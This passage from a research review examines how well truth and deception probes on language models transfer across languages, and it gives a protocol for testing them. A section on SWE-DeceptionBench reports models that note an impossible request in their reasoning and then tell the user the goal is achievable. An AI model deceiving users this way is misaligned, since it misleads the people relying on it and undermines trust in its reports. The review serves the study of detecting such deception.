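The within-language detectors work fairly well even where the models do badly. Llama-70B named the right capital for 86% of the English questions but only 31% of the Urdu questions, yet the within-language AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.71. On factual questions, the English-trained detectors missed most of the information that the within-language detectors picked up, and their performance in Urdu was close to chance.

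The probes also did worse in all four languages than semantic entropy, a method that needs no training. It samples 20 answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. On the factual questions, it scored about 0.66 in each language.

Training one detector on all five languages brought scores back to their within-language levels. This isn't zero-shot transfer, because the training data included 80% of the labelled questions in the target language. The result shows that a single classifier can work for all five languages, but it doesn't show that English data helps in Urdu. With 256 hidden units, the classifier could learn a separate rule for each language.

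### The Urdu example

Datta and colleagues explain the failure with an invented example in which a single number represents each answer. In English, wrong answers average −5 and correct ones 5, with a standard deviation of 1. In Urdu, wrong answers average 10 and correct ones −10. The two classes are almost perfectly separable in each language, but a threshold fitted to English misclassifies nearly every Urdu answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that Urdu needs its own classifier.

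They describe this as a problem with the English threshold, but the order of the classes has flipped, so it is an extreme direction error with an AUROC of 0. A pure threshold error would have left the AUROC at 1.0.

The measured results don't show a reversal like the one in the example. Most AUROCs for English-trained detectors on factual questions were between 0.5 and 0.7, and the lowest for any of these detectors was 0.41, for Mistral-7B on Urdu capitals. The English direction therefore seems largely unrelated to the Urdu one.

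The results aren't evidence of a threshold error in Urdu either, because the researchers report transfer only as AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A shift in the activations could still have caused some of the drop in AUROC, since these detectors have a hidden layer and so aren't linear.

### Transfer between English and Arabic

Some detectors do transfer on freely written answers, depending on the model. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested six models on 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic. GPT-4o graded the answers, and a bilingual annotator agreed with its grades on 91% of a sample of 180. The AUROCs, averaged over six training runs, were:

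| Model | English to Arabic | Arabic to Arabic | Arabic to English | English to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Only Phi-4-mini's detectors transfer almost without loss in both directions. Aya's detectors transfer well from English to Arabic but poorly the other way, while Ministral's do better from Arabic to English. Across the six models, detectors lose an average of 12 points from English to Arabic and 13 points from Arabic to English. With only 193 test questions, differences of a few points between models could be due to chance.

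Alansari and colleagues suggest that the Arabic-focused models, ALLaM and SILMA, do worst because their training aligned the two languages less closely. That is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it.

These detectors measure how much the model's activations change from one layer to another, averaged over the answer's tokens, rather than using the activations themselves as ordinary linear probes do. They combine this with similar measures of the model's attention and statistics about its output token probabilities. Successful transfer between English and Arabic would therefore show only that wrong answers in both languages go with similar changes between layers, not that the languages share a truth direction.

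For the cross-lingual tests, the researchers also rescaled each feature separately in each language so that its values followed a standard normal distribution. This requires examples from the target language, but they can be unlabelled. The rescaling removes differences between languages in each feature's average and spread, so those differences can't explain the remaining failures.

In SILMA, the problem comes from the hidden-state features, which measure changes in the activations. A detector trained on these features alone in English had an AUROC of 0.32 in Arabic, well below chance, while one trained in Arabic reached 0.76. The relationship between these features and wrong answers does seem to reverse between languages, as in the Urdu example. An English-trained detector using only attention features scored 0.71 in Arabic.

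The paper concludes that hidden-state features are the most informative and transferable, but the results in its appendix support this only within a language. Averaged over models, detectors trained only on hidden-state features scored 0.70 within a language and 0.56 across languages. Those trained only on attention features fell less, from 0.67 to 0.61. The best combination across languages was attention features with token probabilities, which averaged 0.64. Adding hidden-state features lowered that average to 0.61.

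A second Arabic dataset, HalluScore, helps separate the effect of language from the effect of the questions. Detectors trained on HalluScore averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions, compared with 0.63 for detectors trained on the English versions of TruthfulQA. Changing the training questions therefore reduced AUROC less than changing the training language.

### Mixed Hindi and English

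Transfer looks much better in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, which applies linear probes trained on Hindi or English to Hinglish. The dataset has 1,190 English, 2,242 Hindi and 2,242 Hinglish items, each with a passage and a question that the passage answers. The Hinglish is synthetic, made by replacing a target of 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words in the Hindi items with English words from a bilingual dictionary. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters produced 17,022 answers.

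On Hinglish, English-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94, and Hindi-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Compared with Hinglish-trained probes, the English-trained probes scored 0.04 lower on average and the Hindi-trained probes 0.02 higher.

A transferred probe shouldn't normally beat one trained on the target language, and overlap between the training and test data may explain why it did here. Every Hinglish test item is an altered copy of a Hindi item, and the Hindi probes were trained on all the Hindi items. Many of the test questions probably also have an English counterpart in the English training data. These tests may therefore show only that the probes still work when the wording of questions from their training data changes.

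The models also gave very few answers that counted as correct:

| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

Mistral answered under 1% of the Hinglish questions correctly, which is at most 22 answers, so its AUROCs are unreliable. Llama's are more reliable, and range from 0.90 to 0.92 for English-trained probes and from 0.95 to 0.96 for Hindi-trained ones.

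Such a steep fall is surprising when the passage contains the answer, and the grading may explain part of it. An answer counts as correct if it shares enough words with the reference, so a right answer in English would be marked wrong if the reference is in Hindi. Datta and colleagues found that their models often answered in English until the prompt told them to use the question's language. If that happened here, a probe could score well by detecting the language of the answer.

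Two other results suggest that these labels are unusually easy to predict. English-trained probes scored higher on Hinglish than on English, and one Hindi-trained probe for Mistral reached 0.94 at layer 2, using the last token of the prompt. Layer 2 is very early for the model to have computed an answer, let alone whether that answer would be wrong.

### Translated questions and answers

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) extends this work to French, Bengali and Amharic, using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Its detector takes summary statistics of the activations at many layers, such as their length and spread, and passes them through a transformer and then a group of simpler classifiers. In English, it reaches an AUROC of up to 0.986.

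The paper describes its method as generalising across languages "without language-specific fine-tuning". This could mean zero-shot transfer from English, or training the detector on translated examples while leaving the language model unchanged. Only zero-shot transfer would show that an English-trained detector works in Amharic, so a high Amharic score means little unless we know which test produced it.

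The labels also differ from those in the other three papers, because the models didn't write the answers. Alvi and colleagues gave the models existing pairs of questions and answers, translated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is closer to testing truth probes on statements, since a good translation keeps the label. They checked 100 examples per language from each of two datasets and found 96% of the translations accurate. For French and Amharic, they checked by translating the text back into English.

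In one dataset, the correct answers are reference answers from the TriviaQA quiz dataset, and a small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the wrong ones. The two sources may differ in length or style, and translation could preserve those differences. A probe might then transfer between languages by recognising an answer's source rather than its correctness. A baseline that uses only the wording of the answers in each language would show how much these differences help the probe.

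### The four papers compared

| Paper | Training language | Target languages | Zero-shot AUROC | Within-language AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues, factual questions | English | German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | 0.54–0.64 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Datta and colleagues, multiple-choice | English | German, Hindi, Bengali | 0.61–0.74 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Alansari and colleagues | English | Arabic | 0.43–0.78 | 0.65–0.79 |
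| Alansari and colleagues | Arabic | English | 0.44–0.66 | 0.67–0.83 |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* | English | Hinglish | 0.88–0.94 | 0.89–0.99 |
| *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* | Hindi | Hinglish | 0.94–0.99 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Alvi and colleagues | English, possibly with translations | French, Bangla, Amharic | — | — |

The ranges in the first two rows are across languages, after averaging over models. The other ranges are across models, and for Hinglish also across token positions.

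### Why transfer looks worse than on simple statements

Bürger and colleagues' probe lost only a few points of accuracy between English and German statements, but Datta and colleagues' detectors lost 20 points of AUROC between the same languages on factual questions. Missing information can't explain the larger drop, because the detectors trained on German scored 0.84. Missing information matters more for the Bengali multiple-choice questions, where even a detector trained on Bengali reached only 0.64.

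The choice of activation may be a better explanation. The final-layer activation at the start of an answer largely determines the next token, which on factual questions is usually in the target language. An English-trained detector could learn that answers beginning with certain English words are usually right, which would be little use in Urdu. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer starts with A, B, C or D in every language, the German loss was only about 1 point with the same models and kind of detector.

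The German results by topic fit this explanation too. The loss was about 9 points for capitals, whose names are often the same in both languages, but 19 for official languages and 32 for countries, whose German names often differ. Hindi names are in another script for all three topics, and the Hindi loss was about 15 points for both capitals and countries.

Averaging the activations over up to ten answer tokens also helped, raising the average zero-shot AUROC on factual questions from 0.58 to 0.65 for the three smaller models. It didn't close the gap, which isn't surprising, since the activations still came from the final layer. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer worsened in the final layers, and Wang and colleagues found that the languages' activations diverged there. Datta and colleagues chose the final layer because earlier work had found no benefit from using others.

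The multiple-choice comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation, because those questions also cover different subjects and come with two worked examples. Another possibility is that the models make different kinds of errors in different languages. A model might get an English question wrong because the fact is obscure, and the Urdu version wrong because it doesn't recognise a place name in Urdu script. Both errors would have the same label, but the activations might be quite different. Tests on fixed statements avoid part of this problem, because the label doesn't depend on the model's answer.

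Part of the apparent transfer loss may also come from the grading. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. For capitals, this rule agreed with a human grader on 90% of a sample of English answers but only 80% to 82% in the other languages. Many of the disagreements were correct answers with an unexpected spelling. A within-language detector could learn which spellings the rule tends to reject, but an English-trained one couldn't.

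The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these last two explanations from a real change of direction. Human grading would remove the spelling problem. Comparing only questions that a model gets right in both languages or wrong in both would reduce, but not remove, the difference between kinds of error. Repeating the transfer test at a middle layer with the same answers would show how much of the loss comes from using the final layer.

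## Multilingual test sets and the labels they carry

A fair comparison between languages needs a parallel dataset, in which every item has the same meaning and label in each language. Several multilingual collections nearly meet this standard, but they were built for other uses, so researchers have to convert them before testing a probe. Errors in the conversion or the translation can look like a probe's failure to transfer.

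### What is available

TruthfulQA, the English set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, now exists in many languages. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) provides professional translations into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MTruthfulQA, a GPT-4 translation into eight languages. Three native speakers voted on each translation. On average, a majority accepted 96.4%, and the researchers corrected the rest. *KatotohananQA* (2025) adds a Filipino version.

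BMLAMA-53 has the widest language coverage for simple facts. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza built it from fill-in-the-blank questions for their 2023 paper, *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. Its 53 languages come from the dataset in *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021).

Two collections are about deception. DEFABEL, the data used in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, consists of arguments written by people. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from seven language models to software-engineering requests.

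| Dataset | Languages | Size | Translation | Human checking | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionally translated TruthfulQA | English, Basque, Catalan, Galician, Spanish | 817 questions | Professional | Human translation throughout | Whether an answer is true or a misconception |
| MTruthfulQA | English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Thai, Arabic | 817 questions | GPT-4 | Three native speakers per item | Whether an answer is true or a misconception |
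| BMLAMA-53 | 53 | 3,070 questions, each with about 10 candidate answers | Google Translate for sentence templates, databases for names | Native speakers for German, Hindi and Japanese templates only | Which candidate is correct |
| DEFABEL | German, English | 1,999 German and 804 English texts | None: people wrote separately in each language | Removal of invalid texts | Whether the writer argued against their own belief |
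| SWE-DeceptionBench | Chinese, English | 720 prompts, 5,040 responses | Translated prompts | Human labels for 100 responses | Whether the model deceived or helped a user to deceive |

Larger sets exist for hallucination. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) covers 215 languages, but its labels record whether an answer is faithful to a source text. An answer that accurately repeats a false passage would count as faithful, so these labels can't replace truth labels.

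### From questions to true and false statements

TruthfulQA gives each question a set of correct answers and a set of incorrect ones. A truth probe needs standalone statements, half of them true, but the answers often depend on the question. For example, one correct answer to a question about US law is "There are no laws about what you can do to a flag." Without the question, this is false, because other countries have such laws. Someone has to rewrite each answer as a full sentence and then balance the true and false statements.

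The wrong answers are popular misconceptions, which is useful for probing because a probe that only detects familiar claims should do badly. But models have learned some of these misconceptions too. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, every base (not instruction-tuned) model answered that two new earthworms form. If a probe then scores that claim as true, it may be correctly detecting the model's belief.

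Labelling the models' own answers instead creates another problem, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. In a human evaluation of 100 questions, the base version of Llama 3 70B answered 36% truthfully in English and 58% in Spanish, but its answers were informative 98% of the time in English and only 67% in Spanish. A probe trained on the Spanish labels could do well partly by detecting non-answers. As Ren and colleagues point out, benchmarks like this mostly measure accuracy, so a wrong answer isn't evidence of a lie.

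BMLAMA-53 needs more conversion. For "Steve Jobs worked for ___", the candidates are Apple, Nintendo, Google, WWE, Alexandria, Germany, Yahoo, Berlin, BBC and Microsoft. Filling in Apple gives a true claim, and any other candidate is supposed to give a false one. But "Steve Jobs worked for Alexandria" is odd as well as false, and a probe could detect the oddity rather than the falsehood. False claims should therefore use a wrong answer of the right type, such as Nintendo.

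Some questions also have several right answers. Replacing "German" with "French" in "The official language of Switzerland is German" produces another true claim. *Fair Fact-Checking* took its false claims from these candidate lists, so some of the claims it labels false about official languages and shared borders may be true.

The fixed templates also cause grammatical errors. Kassner and colleagues note that the French word for "in" depends on the country ("à Chypre", "au Mexique", "en Inde"), but the dataset allows only one template per relation. These errors could reveal the label if they were more common in false claims. Using each country equally often in true and false claims would prevent this. BMLAMA-17 may be a better starting point for studies that need fewer languages. It has 6,792 questions in 17 languages and draws on *X-FACTR* (2020), whose human translators took account of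 gender and inflection.

### How a correct translation can spoil an item

If every mistranslation reversed a label, an uncorrected error rate of 3.6% would limit a perfect probe to 96.4% accuracy. That loss is comparable to the few-point gap Bürger and colleagues found between English and German. Votes on translation quality catch many mistranslations, but some labels can be wrong even when the translation is accurate.

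Whether a statement is true can depend on place and time. "The minimum age for buying beer is 21" is true for an American reader, but a German reader will take it to be about Germany, where the age is 16. An earlier analysis that Calvo Figueras and colleagues cite found that 529 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions depend on place or time and the other 288 are universal. VeritasQA, a dataset in English, Spanish, Catalan and Galician, keeps those 288 and adds 65 new ones. This makes the labels more stable but the questions easier, since instruction-tuned models did much better on the universal questions than on the others.

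Names in a test set can hint at the answer. Kassner and colleagues note that it is easy to guess the birthplace of someone with an Italian-sounding name. Translation can add or remove such clues. In "The official language of the Netherlands is Dutch", the names of the country and the language don't look alike, but the German version pairs "Niederlande" with "Niederländisch". A probe could then succeed in German by detecting similar words.

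**Claims about words.** Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish words become trivial when translated into Spanish. "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" becomes a claim that "uno" means "uno". Only the true claims repeat a word, so the task no longer requires knowledge of Spanish vocabulary. Misconceptions about English words are also hard to translate. TruthfulQA asks what "coma" originally stood for, and the professional translators had to add "in English" to the question and leave the supposed acronym, "Cessation Of Motor Activity", in English.

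**Negation.** "Vegetarians must not eat cheese" is false, since most do. The word-for-word German version, "Vegetarier müssen keinen Käse essen", is true, because it means they don't have to eat it. The English negation applies to eating cheese, and the German one to the obligation.

A native speaker who judges the translated sentence without seeing the English would catch the beer and cheese examples. Finding the other two kinds requires a baseline in every language that predicts the label from wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that such a baseline scores close to chance on most of the English truth datasets, but this may not hold for their translations.

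### When a model's answer depends on the language

Whether a statement should be labeled a lie depends on what the model believes, and the model's answers can change with the language. Kassner and colleagues had mBERT, an early multilingual model, fill in the blank in "X was created in ___" for the same set of facts in different languages. Its most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch.

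Newer models also give different answers in different languages. Calvo Figueras and colleagues give the example of a model asked who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life". In English, it answered that the line is often attributed to Virginia Woolf, but without definitive proof. It also named Woolf in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, but in Basque it named the psychologist Abraham Maslow. If Maslow is the model's settled answer in Basque, then answering "Woolf" in Basque to mislead someone is a lie, even though it matches the English answer.

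Such differences are common. Qi and colleagues scored how similarly a model ranks the candidate answers in two languages, with 100% meaning identical rankings. BLOOM-3b averaged 25%. Because their formula weights the top answer heavily, this means that a pair of languages shared a top answer on fewer than a third of the questions, on average. The eight more recent models in *Fair Fact-Checking* were more consistent, but in other languages they still misjudged 15.7% of the claims they judged correctly in English.

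A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, as Llama-3B's Arabic results showed. A probe might recover the fact, but it would be circular to use one probe to define the beliefs that another is tested on. Checking the model's answers is safer, although it discards some facts that the model encodes but can't express.

### A knowledge check for each language

Liars' Bench has a suitable rule for instructed lies. As *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes it, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. For a multilingual test, both halves of this rule have to apply in the target language:

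1. Write several neutral versions of each question in that language, without a role or an incentive. For true-or-false questions, include the opposite claim, so that a model that always answers "true" fails.
2. Ask each version in a new conversation. Have a native speaker compare the answers, or an automatic grader that agrees well with one, and accept variant spellings.
3. Record a belief only if the answers agree with one another. The belief can be wrong.
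4. Give the model a reason to lie, in the same language, and label its response a lie if it presents as true something that contradicts the recorded belief.

One true-or-false question isn't enough to establish that a model knows a fact. Suppose a model knows 70 of 100 facts in Urdu and guesses on the other 30. If a researcher keeps every item the model gets right on one question, about 15 of the 85 kept items will be lucky guesses. Requiring three correct answers per item would reduce this to about 4 in 74, provided the guesses are independent. Asking the same question three times doesn't achieve this, because the model may repeat its guess.

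Small changes in wording affect the answers. Calvo Figueras and colleagues also translated TruthfulQA by machine and found almost the same average truthfulness as with the professional translation. But the label changed for about 100 items per experiment, and in many cases a synonym was enough to trigger the untruthful answer.

The check sorts items by whether the two languages agree:

| Settled answer in English | Settled answer in the target language | Use in a test of lies |
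|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Main comparison |
| Correct | Wrong | Separate set, with labels based on the target-language answer |
| Correct | None | Leave out, but report how many |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Separate set of honest errors and true statements that are lies |

Copying the English lie labels to the second group would reverse them whenever the model gives either of its two settled answers. These items are still worth keeping because they separate the facts from what the model believes in each language.

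When the main comparison is restricted to shared knowledge, the remaining facts tend to be famous ones. The restriction also removes more items as the number of languages grows. If each of seven languages lost 15.7% of the items independently, only about 30% would remain in all seven, though real losses overlap and would leave more. Filtering each pair of languages separately keeps more items, but Qi and colleagues warn that the pairs then contain different questions and their results are hard to compare. Reporting both versions would show how much the choice of filter affects the results.

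Another option is to put the fact in the prompt. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, has a category in which the system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. A separate question about beliefs is unnecessary in English, because the model has just read the facts, but a simple comprehension question would still be advisable in a language the model reads poorly.

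### Why human lies are a poor substitute

DEFABEL defines deception by belief, as a test of lies should, but the belief is the writer's, not that of the model being probed. In the later German version and the English version, each participant saw ten statements, such as "Camels store fat in their hump", and chose the one they believed most strongly. After confirming the choice and giving reasons, they wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. In the first German version, participants reported their beliefs only after writing, which may have changed those beliefs.

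When a language model processes the DEFABEL texts, it isn't lying, and it has little evidence about whether the writer was. None of the linguistic cues the researchers tested correlated significantly with the labels, and the classifiers they tried performed near chance. If a deception probe failed on the German texts, we would learn almost nothing about transfer. The procedure would be useful with a model in the participant's place, since it produces an honest and a deceptive argument on the same topic in both languages.

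In other collections of human lies, the cues also vary between cultures, which is a further problem. Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021), in *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension*, analysed eleven datasets in five languages from six countries. They found signs that people from different cultures use pronouns and emotional language differently when they deceive, and concluded that a single approach can't handle every language.

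### The dataset that is still missing

A proper test needs honest and deceptive responses that the same model produced in several languages, to prompts with the same meaning. Researchers also need the model's weights to compute activations. Each response needs a record of what the model believes, collected in the same language as the response. The instructions for the honest responses should be as similar as possible to those for the lies. The data should also include honest mistakes, and lies that the model was not asked to tell.

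Translating an English dataset wouldn't be enough. DolusChat, the largest training set used for the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested, has 129,776 truthful and dishonest responses. A German translation of one of its lies would be text the model never produced, about a fact it may not be able to recall in German.

No published dataset seems to meet this description as of October 2026. The dataset used in *Rift* covers only capital cities and one small model, and it uses a role-play instruction only for the lies.

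SWE-DeceptionBench is broader and closer to what is needed. In half of its prompts, a user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a system has no defects. The model writes down its reasoning and then its answer. The response counts as deceptive if the model notes the problem in its reasoning but presents the goal as achievable in its answer, and as a capability failure if the model misses the problem. Each response therefore comes with its own evidence of what the model believed, so its label doesn't have to be carried over from the other language.

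In the other half, the user openly asks for help deceiving someone else, for example by writing a false deployment report. The user knows the report is false, so the model isn't lying to the user. That leaves 2,520 responses for a test of lies. Kimi-K2.6, one of the seven language models under test, labeled them. Its labels matched human labels on 46 of 50 responses of this kind.

Deception rates on the impossible requests were similar overall, at 57.1% in Chinese and 58.8% in English. But for Qwen3.7-Max, the English rate was 12.8 percentage points higher, so at least 23 of its 180 prompt pairs must have different labels in the two languages. Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in about 2% of these responses and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about 96%, so each provides few examples of one class for training or testing a probe.

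The researchers used all seven models through their providers' interfaces and collected no activations. For any model with public weights, someone could compute activations by running the saved prompts and responses through it again. A probe on the answer would also have access to the written reasoning, which may include an explicit plan to gloss over the problem. To find out whether the probe detects anything beyond what is written there, a researcher would have to compare it with a classifier that reads the reasoning as text.

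## How to design a cross-lingual probe test

When a probe trained on English is tested on German sentences, its accuracy alone is hard to interpret. It can be too high because the training data included the same facts in English, or too low because of poor translations or a misplaced threshold. The protocol below, for truth probes on a parallel dataset, is meant to rule out such explanations. Deception probes need a few changes and a knowledge check in each language.

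### Split by fact and freeze the probe

A researcher should split the data by fact, not by sentence. One city gives at least four English statements, since it can be paired with the right country or a wrong one, and each pairing can be negated. These statements and their translations into every target language all belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe could learn from the English training data that "Bhopal" together with "India" means true, and then classify the German sentence correctly from the names alone. Data for deception probes should be split by scenario in the same way.

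With 600 facts, the test could run like this:

1. Train a probe at every layer on the English statements for 300 facts.
2. Choose the layer, token position and threshold using the English statements for another 100 facts. Change nothing after this.
3. Score the frozen probe on the remaining 200 facts, in English and in each target language.
4. In each target language, train a within-language probe on the same 300 facts, make its choices on the same 100, and score it on the same 200.
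5. Refit only the English probe's threshold, using target-language statements for the 100 validation facts, and score it again on the 200 test facts.

Choosing the layer before testing on German keeps a researcher from mistaking noise for transfer. On 100 balanced test items, a probe at chance has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. The best of 32 independent probes at chance would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller, but picking the best layer on the German test data will still overstate transfer.

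Plotting the German scores for every layer is still useful. If another layer looks better than the one chosen on English, the researcher should confirm it on a language that was not used to choose either layer.

The within-language probe needs the same training facts as the English probe. With fewer facts, it would set the ceiling too low and make the transferred probe look better than it is. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) estimates a similar ceiling for deception probes by training a new probe on half of each test set and scoring it on the other half.

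### Report more than one score

Each of these scores, reported for each language, prevents a different mistake:

| Score | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy at the English threshold | The probe is ready to use because it ranks statements well |
| Zero-shot AUROC | The direction is wrong, when only the threshold is |
| Accuracy after refitting the threshold | The probe needs complete retraining |
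| Within-language accuracy and AUROC | Transfer failed, when the model encodes little about truth in that language |

A probe tested on a new language can nearly match the AUROC of a probe trained on that language and still give less accurate probabilities. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers to French questions were correct, then tested it on other languages. On Spanish answers, the French probe had an AUROC of 0.82, only about 0.01 below that of a Spanish-trained probe. But its predicted probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the Spanish-trained probe.

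Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that errors in the probabilities reflect differences in the model's accuracy between languages. That can't be the main reason here, because its accuracy on these questions was 18% in both French and Spanish. A shift in the Spanish activations is more likely, and it would also cause a threshold error.

Refitting the threshold needs labels from the target language, so the result is no longer zero-shot. Those labels also have to come from outside the test set. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, trained a multilingual model, XLM-R, on English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adjusting only the constant added to each class's score raised its average accuracy over 15 languages from 81.0% to 82.4%. They call this adjustment "a form of cheating" because it used the class proportions of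 the evaluation set, and they tuned the constants on separate data for their final results.

### Separate translation from language

A drop in accuracy on translated sentences may come mostly from the translation rather than the change of language. Artetxe and colleagues collected 2,490 examples that native speakers wrote in Spanish, then had professionals translate them into English. A model trained on English scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals but only 77.5% on the English translations. Since the model did worse in the language it was trained on, translation must have hurt accuracy more than changing language did.

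They think this happens because translators translate the two sentences of each example separately. The translations then share fewer words, and the model relies on shared words to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. A truth probe usually reads one sentence at a time, so it wouldn't have exactly this problem, but it could have a similar one if it relies on a resemblance between words, such as the names of a country and its language, that translation changes.

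The remedy is to test the probe on several versions of the same facts. The scores below are hypothetical:

| Version of the test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original English | 95% |
| English, machine-translated into German and back | 92% |
| German, machine translation | 87% |
| German, human translation | 90% |

The probe scores 8 points lower on the machine-translated German than on the original English, but this comparison alone probably overstates the effect of language. The probe also loses 3 points on back-translated English, where the language hasn't changed, and scores 3 points higher on the human translation than on the machine translation. The effect of language is therefore probably closer to 5 points.

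Back-translation is an imperfect control. As *M-GATE* (2026) notes, it mixes the quality of the translations in both directions, so it can exaggerate the damage from a single translation. It can also hide damage if the second translation reverses an error in the first. For example, "Vegetarians must not eat cheese" could be mistranslated into a German sentence meaning that vegetarians don't have to eat cheese, then come back as the original English, although the German has the opposite truth value. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that frontier models tend to reproduce awkward wording rather than correct it, so back-translation is less likely to hide that problem.

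A native speaker should check every label after translation, because automatic checks aren't good enough to find labels that translation has reversed. *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically* (2026) combined two such checks for Yoruba, one based on back-translation and one on the similarity of sentence vectors. Together they accepted only 75 of 100 human translations, yet they also accepted 22 of 39 pairs in which a script had negated the English sentence. These counts are rough because some of the scripted edits were faulty.

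Mistranslations can lower accuracy as much as a real failure of transfer. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied DeepL translations of five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Models' accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on items with translation errors, after controlling for whether the model answered the English version correctly and for faults in the English. In one French item, DeepL translated the moral judgement "Wrong" as "Faux", which means "false".

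Even perfect translations leave an imbalance if every statement was originally written in English. Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing the items separately in each language, or writing them in another language and translating them into English. A truth test could include, say, 200 facts first written in German. If the English probe's performance drops less on these facts than on German translations, translation caused part of the original drop.

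### Don't translate the model's responses

When a model replies in German, a researcher could translate the reply into English, run the translation through the model, and apply the English probe. This may be useful in practice, but it doesn't test whether the probe works on German, because the probe only receives activations for English text.

Instead of saving activations during the conversation, a researcher can run the original German prompt and reply through the same model again. The same tokens produce the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. An English translation of the reply has different tokens, so it produces the activations of a model reading English text. If the researcher also leaves out the original prompt, those activations contain no information about the incentive to lie.

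The two procedures can even require opposite verdicts. One example is the model that attributes a quotation to Woolf in English but to Maslow in Basque. If it lies in Basque by naming Woolf, the English translation of the lie matches its English belief, so a probe that works perfectly on the translation could label the lie honest.

### Find out what the wording gives away

A wording-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score is possible without the model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* builds one for truth probes by counting the words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters in each statement. It then trains several kinds of classifier to predict the label from these counts, using the probe's own training split, and calls the best classifier's score the floor. For statements that compare two numbers, the floor is 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score on these is little evidence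 that the probe detects more than wording.

To get the transfer floor, the researcher trains the text classifier on one dataset and tests it unchanged on another, as with the probe. The paper compares these floors with the accuracies Marks and Tegmark reported for mass-mean probes on two Llama-2 models:

| Training statements | Test statements | Transfer floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
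|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Spanish words, negated | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The floor of 0.35 is below chance because the negated data repeats every city-country pair from the affirmative data with the opposite label. The classifier memorised some of these pairs, so it got them wrong when "not" appeared. A simpler linear classifier memorised less and scored 0.47.

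Translation keeps the label, so the same memorisation would raise a score rather than lower it. "Bhopal" is identical in English and German, and "India" and "Indien" share most of their letters. Even a text classifier could appear to transfer if the training data contained the English originals of the German test statements. Splitting the data by fact prevents this, and the transfer floor shows whether any clues remain.

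For Hindi, however, a letter-based baseline would score close to chance whatever the data, because the English training text contains almost no Devanagari letters. A better baseline for such languages is a multilingual text classifier. A researcher can build one from a sentence-embedding model that maps a sentence and its translations to similar vectors, by training a logistic regression on the labeled English vectors and using it to classify the Hindi ones.

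*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses this kind of embedding baseline for a different task, in which probes predict what capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes were 79% accurate, while the embedding and word-sequence baselines reached about 62%. If a multilingual text classifier did as well as a truth probe in Hindi, the probe's accuracy wouldn't be evidence of anything specific to the model under study.

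The floor also gives a way to compare languages with different ceilings. The paper measures how much of the available room a probe recovers:

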